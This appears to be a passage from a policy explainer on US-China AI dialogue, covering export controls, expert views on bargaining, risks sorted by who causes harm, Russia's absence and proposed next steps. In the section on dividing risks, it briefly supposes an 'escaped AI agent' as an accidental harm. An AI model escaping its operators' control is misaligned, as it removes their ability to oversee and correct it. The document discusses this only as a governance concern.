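Negotiators looking for further subjects can draw on *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares the risks identified in more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries, and the ways proposed to govern them. The researchers read the documents in the original languages and compared them using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive that sorts AI laws and policies by subject.

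One comparison of US and Chinese documents found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Documents from both countries raised concerns about unreliable AI systems and about systems whose workings users cannot understand. They also supported involving many kinds of organisations in governing AI and using AI to improve safety.

The study is useful evidence that the two countries' views on AI overlap enough to give them something to discuss. It is much weaker evidence about how any later bargaining would go. Governments and companies can endorse reliability without giving anything up, and the study measures what they wrote, which may differ from what they would accept from a rival. Unreliable and opaque systems are also very different problems from biological weapons or state hacking.

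The comparison is also out of date, because it appeared before Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and before China added loss of control to the principles of its safety framework that September. A new comparison might show that the Chinese government now agrees more with American researchers about catastrophic risks, and the American government less.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China objected to the restrictions in Geneva in 2024, and chips have remained a background issue in the talks since then.

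Just before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own industry. The limits on renting may hurt China more than the limits on buying. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it could no longer rent chips abroad at all.

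The United States also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about it on 16 November, said that countries should not form closed and exclusive groups in AI, according to China News Service. Xi still met Trump three days later.

Export controls have therefore not prevented small steps such as a dialogue or an incident channel. They are a more serious obstacle to any limit on AI development. If China accepted a cap on training while its companies had fewer chips, it would be agreeing to stay behind. The controls also make Chinese officials suspicious of American safety proposals, since the US government is openly trying to slow China down.

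### Should the United States bargain with China?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too highly as a means of competition to take "aggressive action together", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). American experts disagree about what to seek from Beijing in the meantime.

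#### Tighten controls first

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects China to accept no real constraint as long as it believes it can catch up. He wants tighter export controls.

China's behaviour so far is consistent with his prediction. It has agreed to talk, to give warnings and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, none of which slows its AI industry. But the United States has given up no more than China has. Bessent ruled out a pause, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Both governments would have acted in much the same way if each were waiting for the other to move first.

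There is less evidence that tighter controls would make China more willing. Chinese leaders who lost hope of catching up might want limits on the United States and might offer something in return. Or they might refuse any limit that made their weaker position permanent, as the follower does in Roussel and colleagues' model. Four years of controls have produced no visible Chinese concession on AI safety. Supporters can reply that the controls have never been tight, because Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad, so the rules of November 2026 will be a better test.

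#### Exchange technical information

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from the two countries to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. They would leave chips and open-weight models out of the talks.

So far the two governments have put the AI dialogue inside their trade consultations, where the same officials handle tariffs. This helps because those officials meet often and have their leaders' attention, but it also ties AI safety to unrelated disputes. China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend an AI dialogue just as easily after a quarrel over tariffs.

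Bessent's plan to compare tests is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder it. Neither government has announced such an exchange, so it is not yet known whether this approach works between them.

#### Act in parallel

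The record best supports Sheehan's proposal that each country take the safety steps it wants anyway and tell the other about them. Both governments have done more at home, through China's testing rules and the American restrictions on Anthropic's models, than they have agreed to do together.

The second half of the proposal has made less progress. If the two countries do not hold the dialogue, neither has a regular way to explain its measures or ask about the other's. Parallel steps can also leave large gaps, because each government decides for itself what is enough. For example, no American rule can strengthen the safeguards on Chinese open-weight models.

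These positions are partly compatible. Someone who shares McGuire's low expectations of China has a good reason to favour parallel measures, since they don't require a Chinese concession. Washington could also keep its export controls while exchanging test methods, as it did when it agreed to the incident channel. The positions would conflict if the United States offered more chips in return for Chinese limits on AI. McGuire's argument counts against that trade because the chips would help China catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a trade of this kind over open-weight models.

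### Dividing the problem by who causes the harm

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua researcher who proposed "negative lists" of unacceptable attacks, would begin with misuse by non-state actors. This approach sorts risks by who causes the harm rather than by type, as the common ranking does. The two countries would work together against criminals who use AI for hacking and terrorists who use it for biological attacks, but their cooperation would not cover their own armed forces and spies.

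Governments that agree to act against certain users avoid the difficulty of limiting one of a model's abilities without limiting the rest.

It also builds on existing cooperation. In Shenzhen, Xi said joint work against drugs and telephone and online fraud had produced good results and could go further. Bessent described the aim of the AI talks in similar terms in May. Yet the commitments that followed have mostly dealt with other causes of harm.

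| Who causes the harm | What the two governments have agreed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody, because it is an accident** | The incident channel | A definition, staff and rules for responding |
| **Non-state actors** | Police cooperation on fraud, and a stated aim for the AI talks | Any published commitment about AI |
| **Governments** | The Lima statement, and the military understanding as Bessent describes it | Anything on state hacking, and a Chinese account of the understanding |

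It is often hard to tell who is behind an attack, especially when hackers work both for a state and for themselves. A government may have to decide whether to retaliate long before investigators finish. A government that promised to act against criminals could also pretend to comply by arresting hackers who were no longer useful and protecting the rest.

Accidents don't fit the division well either, because an escaped AI agent belongs to someone who never meant to attack. They need a separate arrangement, which the incident channel could provide. Biology fits best, because neither government would want to protect a terrorist engineering a virus, and both could act against one without discussing their own military laboratories.

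### Where is Russia?

Russia takes no part in the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Its absence matters more for hacking and nuclear weapons than for rules about training and testing models.

President Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three leaders issued a joint statement that day. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which does not mention AI. The leaders could have added the Lima commitment on human control of nuclear weapons in one sentence.

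Russia has a particular reason to discuss the subject because in the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, known in the West as Dead Hand, that could send launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how much the system depended on people. The new three-way dialogue would be a natural place to ask whether Russia would make the same promise as the United States and China.

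An AI incident that began in Russia could also cause trouble between the United States and China. If Russian criminals attacked an American bank with agents built on a Chinese open-weight model, investigators would find Chinese software and might at first suspect China. Washington could ask Beijing about the attack through their existing channel, but neither government would have a similar channel for AI with Moscow.

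### What should the two governments do next?

The incident channel is the obvious place to begin, because both leaders have already approved it and neither would lose much by making it work. Each government could name an office that answers at any hour, and the two could agree on a short list of reportable events and practise with an invented accident. The exercise would reveal problems such as unclear translations or officials who lack permission to reply, without requiring any secret information.

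Testing before release is a promising subject for the dialogue. Bessent put it on the American agenda, and Abiri argues in Caixin that the next question worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. In Yuyuan Tantian's article, agreeing on what counts as a serious risk comes first. Officials could work on both by starting with one danger. A Chinese and an American institute could each describe the test result that would lead them to delay a model's release because of its biological abilities, then compare answers to see whether they mean the same thing by "serious".

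China's wish to bring in more countries will be harder to satisfy because Kratsios objects to global governance. The two governments could avoid that dispute by agreeing to notify any other country affected by an incident without including it in the dialogue. American states may also act on their own. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could move first while federal cooperation remained slow. California cannot represent the United States in foreign affairs, but many leading AI companies have their headquarters there, so its safety rules could give Chinese regulators something to compare with their own.

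Washington and Beijing need to put their military understanding in writing. If they cannot agree on what "major" means, they could start with the uses of AI most likely to cause a nuclear war by mistake, such as systems that warn of incoming missiles. They could promise that a person will check such a warning against a second source before passing it to a leader. Neither side could easily verify that the other was keeping this promise, but each already has reason to keep it for its own safety.

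In Miami, Trump and Xi could make progress simply by setting a date for the delayed dialogue and announcing who will staff the channel. If tariffs take up the whole meeting, that would strengthen the case for moving AI out of the trade talks.
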